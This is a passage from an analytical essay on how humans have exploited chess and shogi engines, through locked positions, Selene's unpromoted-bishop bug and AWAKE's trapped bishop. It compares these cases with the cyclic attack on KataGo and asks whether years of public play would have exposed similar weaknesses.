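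Other players routinely used locked positions. Copeland, who admits that his memory is a little shaky, recalls watching masters on the Internet Chess Club, an online server, manage to draw against engines by closing the position. They then found ways to win by trial and error, since the engine kept repeating its strategic errors from earlier games. A reader of Mackenzie's blog described Nakamura giving up a piece or two for a blockade in one-minute games against engines, then drawing under the fifty-move rule.

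Nakamura's server rating was about 3300 and the computer's was about 3600. Under the Elo formula he could expect to score about 0.15 points per game, so each draw, worth 0.5, raised his rating. He also drew regularly while a piece down, which suggests that his results came from something more specific than general playing strength.

The speed of these games makes them harder to interpret. In the 2008 game, Rybka had three minutes for 271 moves, an average of about two-thirds of a second per move, and it had much less than that by the end. More time might not have stopped it from locking the position, but it could well have prevented the final collapse.

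### Selene and the unpromoted bishop

The most instructive cases in shogi come from the Denosen, a series of public matches between professionals and programs. On 21 March 2015, Takuya Nagase beat the program Selene when it failed to respond to a check. The Kindai University lecture slides *ルール通りに動くゲームAIの作成* ("Making a game AI that follows the rules") show the position.

Selene had just put a pawn on 2g, a square in its own camp. Nagase captured the pawn with his bishop, giving check, but did not promote the bishop. A bishop that enters the enemy camp may promote to a stronger piece, and players almost always promote it. Selene could not recognise the move, so it played a silver to 2b and left its king in check. This is illegal, so Selene lost immediately.

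According to the slides, a programmer might forget such a move because promoting a pawn, bishop or rook makes it stronger, so leaving out the unpromoted versions seems to lose nothing. The exceptions come from the rule against giving checkmate with a dropped pawn. In a 1983 game against Yasuharu Oyama, Koji Tanigawa left his bishop unpromoted because a promoted one would have made his later pawn drop an illegal checkmate. In 2008 another professional, Sugimoto, used the rule in defence. His unpromoted bishop could not capture the pawn that his opponent wanted to drop, so the drop would have been checkmate and was therefore forbidden.

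Selene's mistake was a programming fault. The program didn't process the move that had produced the position, so its evaluation could not judge the position correctly. More search would not have helped, but adding the missing move to the code would have fixed the problem completely.

Nagase also wanted to skip the middlegame, where the program was at its best, according to a quote in Yano's student thesis, *戦略的状況において事前情報はプレーヤーの行動に影響を及ぼすか* ("Does prior information affect players' behaviour in strategic situations?"). He therefore left the standard openings early. Yano treats the unpromoted bishop as a deliberate attempt to trigger an error.

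### AWAKE and the trapped bishop

The other famous Denosen game of 2015, between the professional Chikara Akutsu and the program AWAKE, is harder to reconstruct. In the usual account, Akutsu left a tempting gap in his camp, AWAKE dropped a bishop there, and Akutsu trapped it so that he could capture it later. AWAKE's developer is then said to have resigned after very few moves. Yano's thesis lists Akutsu among the professionals who played moves they would never normally play, hoping to provoke an error, but it doesn't mention the bishop or the resignation, and both remain unconfirmed.

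If they are right, the horizon effect is the most likely explanation. Dropping a bishop into the enemy camp threatens to promote it, and a shallow search would find that gain. The opponent needs a few quiet moves to close the exits and attack the bishop, so the bishop's loss could lie beyond the program's search depth. A deeper search would find it. An early resignation would also mean that nobody learned how well AWAKE could have defended after losing the bishop.

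AWAKE finished third in the 2015 world championship, with four wins, two losses and a draw in the final, according to Kosaku in *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響* ("How the evolution of shogi AI has influenced the choice of openings in official games"). Akutsu's win over it is still not comparable to an amateur beating KataGo. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)* (2015) puts the top programs of that year level with the top human players, so a leading professional would have won some games against them without the trap. A much weaker player would have to win with the trap to show that it, rather than the player's strength, produced the result.

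### A draw by impasse

In an earlier Denosen match, in 2013, five professionals played five of the leading shogi programs. Kosaku reports that the programs won three games, lost one and drew one by impasse after both kings had entered enemy territory. The draw is relevant because king entry is the most likely source of misjudged positions in shogi.

Such draws are rare between humans. Kosaku's yearly figures for official professional games from April 2011 to March 2022 add up to 50 draws by impasse and 28,484 decided games, or about one draw for every 570 of them. He also says many programs were still learning from human games in 2013. Those games would have contained very few positions with both kings across the board, although this count leaves out games in which only one king crosses.

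The drawn game shows that a professional could reach an impasse against one of the best programs of the time, but a single draw can't show that the program misjudged its position.

### Comparison with the cyclic attack

The chess row in this table combines the games against Rybka and Fritz. The AWAKE row relies on the usual account of the game being correct.

| | Cause | Repeatable | Works on other engines | Survives more search | Survives a patch |
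|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked positions in chess | Evaluation | Yes, by Copeland's account | Yes, on several older ones | Partly | Partly |
| Selene's bishop | Programming fault | Yes, until fixed | Only with the same fault | Yes | No |
| AWAKE's bishop | Probably the search horizon | Probably | Unknown | Probably not | Probably not |
| Cyclic attack in Go | Evaluation | Yes | Yes | Largely | Yes, in new variations |

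A weakness that more search cannot fix may still be shallow. Selene, for example, would have missed the check no matter how much it searched, but one correction to its code would have ended the exploit. KataGo's trouble with rings is more serious because it also persists after retraining.

Locked positions most resemble the cyclic attack. They form a broad class that players can recognise and can reach by legal moves from the start of a game, and the engine overrates its own side in them. Mackenzie also saw why they would be hard to patch. A programmer could write a routine to detect a completely blocked board, but would then have to decide how to handle positions that are almost blocked. Tseng and colleagues encountered a similar problem when KataGo learned to handle some kinds of ring but not others.

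The main difference is that the cyclic adversary nearly always won, while the chess players usually drew. The win against Rybka also required a bad pawn break and an engine that was short of time. The chess players were also strong. Mackenzie's draw is closer to the cyclic attack, since he expected to lose the same position to a human, but he had weakened the engine and reached the blockade by accident.

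### Locked positions and current engines

These games don't show how Stockfish or Leela would do today. Engines' trouble with locked positions was already well known when they were much weaker. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, about games between Stockfish and a grandmaster helped by Rybka, the annotator suggests that the computer's only weakness may be its failure to recognise unwinnable locked positions.

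Stockfish still made the same underlying error in April 2025, when it gave up a rook to break into Leela's fortress, much as Rybka had done with its pawn break. Leela, however, didn't win as a result. The current version of Stockfish may handle fortresses better, so this needs to be tested again.

Researchers could have Stockfish play the stronger-looking side of many locked positions known to be drawn, and record how often it gives up material as the fifty-move limit approaches and how often the defender can then win. If this happened regularly, an adversary could use a fortress to play for a win instead of the usual draw. If Stockfish nearly always kept shuffling its pieces, or gave up material only when the draw remained safe, this approach would not work.

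### Why odds matches don't reveal exploits

Strong humans now usually need a head start to compete with chess engines. Versions of Leela play people on the chess server Lichess after giving up a knight, a rook or the queen. Such games are a useful test of practical skill, but a human win in one doesn't show that Leela is exploitable.

An exploit has to score more than perfect play would against a perfect opponent. If Leela starts without its queen, perfect play surely wins for the human, so the value of the game for the human is already 1, the maximum score. Leela's exploitability from that position is therefore zero, however badly it plays. A human who fails to win from there has made mistakes.

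Odds games could still provide clues. If club players who locked the position did as well as grandmasters who didn't, researchers would have a reason to try the same plan in games with equal material. But the plan might not carry over, because an engine that starts a queen down has to complicate the game and avoid exchanges, which it doesn't have to do when material is equal.

Kellin Pelrine used the cyclic attack to beat a top Go bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap. An exploit of similar strength in chess might let a club player start a piece down against Stockfish and still win. No public match has shown anything like that.

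Repeated wins with the same line also need careful interpretation. The Asahi Shimbun reported concerns at the 2026 world computer shogi championship that AI might eventually find a strategy for the first player that nobody could beat. An amateur who memorised it would beat every engine when moving first, but through perfect play rather than by exploiting a weakness. A line that beats only one engine is a better sign of a weakness, provided that the engine's opponent can vary the line and still win.

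### What years of public play can rule out

Chess engines have faced curious and competitive opponents for decades. If Stockfish or Leela had a weakness as severe as KataGo's, we might expect someone to have found it by now. The strength of this argument depends on how likely public play is to uncover such a weakness.

Suppose the chance that an engine has a severe weakness is *p* before anyone looks, and the chance that public play would have exposed it is *d*. If nobody has found one, the chance that it exists falls to

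$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If the odds start even (*p* = 0.5), the chance falls to about 9 percent if public play catches 90 percent of such weaknesses (*d* = 0.9), but only to about 41 percent if it catches 30 percent (*d* = 0.3). Neither value of *d* comes from data, but the calculation suggests that people who disagree about chess engines probably differ in their estimates of *d*.

KataGo is a reason to choose a low value. Its weakness with rings apparently went unnoticed from 2019 until researchers trained an adversary. People had the skill to exploit it, since Pelrine could carry out the attack by hand once he had seen how it worked, but they had not tried the right plan. A player who gets most of the plan right but misses the capture still loses by a huge margin, so the result gives them no reason to try again.

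Chess gives people more encouragement than Go to keep looking for an exploit, because a player who locks the position but can't win may still get a draw and can then look for improvements. Copeland remembers the masters on the Internet Chess Club progressing this way, from barely drawing to winning. Public play is therefore more likely to find a chess exploit that yields draws along the way than a Go exploit that yields nothing until it works. This is a good reason to doubt that current engines have a simple, reliable weakness in locked positions, because people have known for years to look there. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the engines are vulnerable to plans no sensible player would try.

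Engines also change, so a weakness in one version may be gone from the next, and a new network may introduce weaknesses of its own. Decades of scrutiny are therefore fully useful only for finding weaknesses that last through many versions. KataGo's weakness lasted through many networks, which makes it more striking that people missed it.

Yano suspected that people also play differently because they fear the machine. He had 24 students play a simplified poker game against each other and 20 play it against a program, after telling the second group that they couldn't outguess it. When the opponent bet and they held the weaker card, players called 71.5 percent of the time against people but only 43 percent against the program. Yano concluded that the program intimidated them. But the program bet with the probabilities of a Nash equilibrium, which make calling and folding equally good on average,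 so folding more often didn't reduce their average winnings. The experiment is at most a hint that people may probe an engine less once they believe it has no weaknesses.

The argument from public play is even weaker in shogi. Kosaku says that humans and programs stopped competing on equal terms after the 2017 Denosen, when Ponanza beat the reigning champion Amahiko Sato 2–0. NNUE and dlshogi, today's leading kinds of engine, became prominent only after that, so professionals have not faced them in matches like those that exposed Selene's weakness. Professionals still study with engines and learn from published games between programs, but someone who uses an engine to learn good moves has little reason to play badly for a hundred moves.

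Programs constantly test each other, and one that misjudges an opening can lose games as a result. Floodgate, a public server for shogi programs, has run since 2008. Kosaku found that several strong programs lowered their evaluation by 100 to 200 points when a player adopted a ranging-rook opening, which moves the rook sideways early on. In 2015 Ponanza even used its first move on an otherwise wasteful king move that encouraged opponents to play such an opening. It won all seven of its games in that year's final. Ranging-rook openings have since become much rarer among top programs, though human professionals still play them often.

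That kind of pressure exposes errors that another strong program can punish through good play. It did not expose the weakness to the cyclic attack in Go because no strong program would choose to play that way, and a weakness in a shogi engine could also go unexposed if exploiting it began with bad moves. Draws are also rare in shogi, so a person looking for such an exploit would, like a Go player, rarely be rewarded for a partly successful attempt.
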